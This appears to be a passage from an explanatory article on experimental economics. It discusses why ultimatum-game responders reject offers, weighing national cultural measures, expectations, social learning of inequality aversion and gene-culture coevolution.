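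Oosterbeek and colleagues found no link between rejection and national measures of individualism, acceptance of unequal power, trust, income or inequality. Proposers offered less in countries where people had more respect for authority, but responders there were not significantly more lenient. Later research has not linked rejection to national measures either. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), for example, found that a country's level of individualism predicts behaviour in the dictator game, but recipients in that game cannot reject offers.

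### Selection or learning?

Responders adjust to the offers they expect. *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making* reports an experiment in which participants refused more unfair offers from a group they expected to be generous than from one they expected to be stingy. Darcet and Sornette proposed this relationship between offers and rejections, but here it arose within a single session, so it does not require selection on payoffs over generations. The weak correlation across the 15 populations suggests that expectations about offers are only one of many influences on rejections.

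People can learn to refuse offers that favour them. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* describes an experiment in which participants learned another person's preferences. At first they mostly refused offers that gave them too little and accepted those that gave them too much. Participants who learned from someone averse to getting either too little or too much changed how often they refused over-generous offers, but those who learned from someone averse only to getting too little did not. Such learning could spread the refusal of generous offers, although refusing them brings the responder no material benefit.

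Henrich and colleagues favour an explanation that combines learning with selection. Groups learn different norms and settle into different stable patterns, and over time these patterns select for genes that make people good at learning, following and enforcing the local norm. This can explain why populations differ, which a single evolved *k* cannot. But it requires that people who break a local norm usually end up worse off. Yasawa proposers would have gained by offering less, so if payoffs maintain their norm of offering 40, those payoffs must come from something the anonymous game removed, such as a good reputation in the village.

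The evidence counts against the form of coevolution that Darcet and Sornette proposed, in which offers determine *k*. Cultural learning better explains why people differ in how much they punish, and especially why some punish generosity. By itself, though, it does not explain why responders everywhere refused low offers more often than even splits, or why students in 16 cities punished free riders to a similar degree. Selection on payoffs may have produced this shared tendency, but so might a general dislike of inequality that evolved for other reasons. Comparing present-day societies cannot show which explanation is right.
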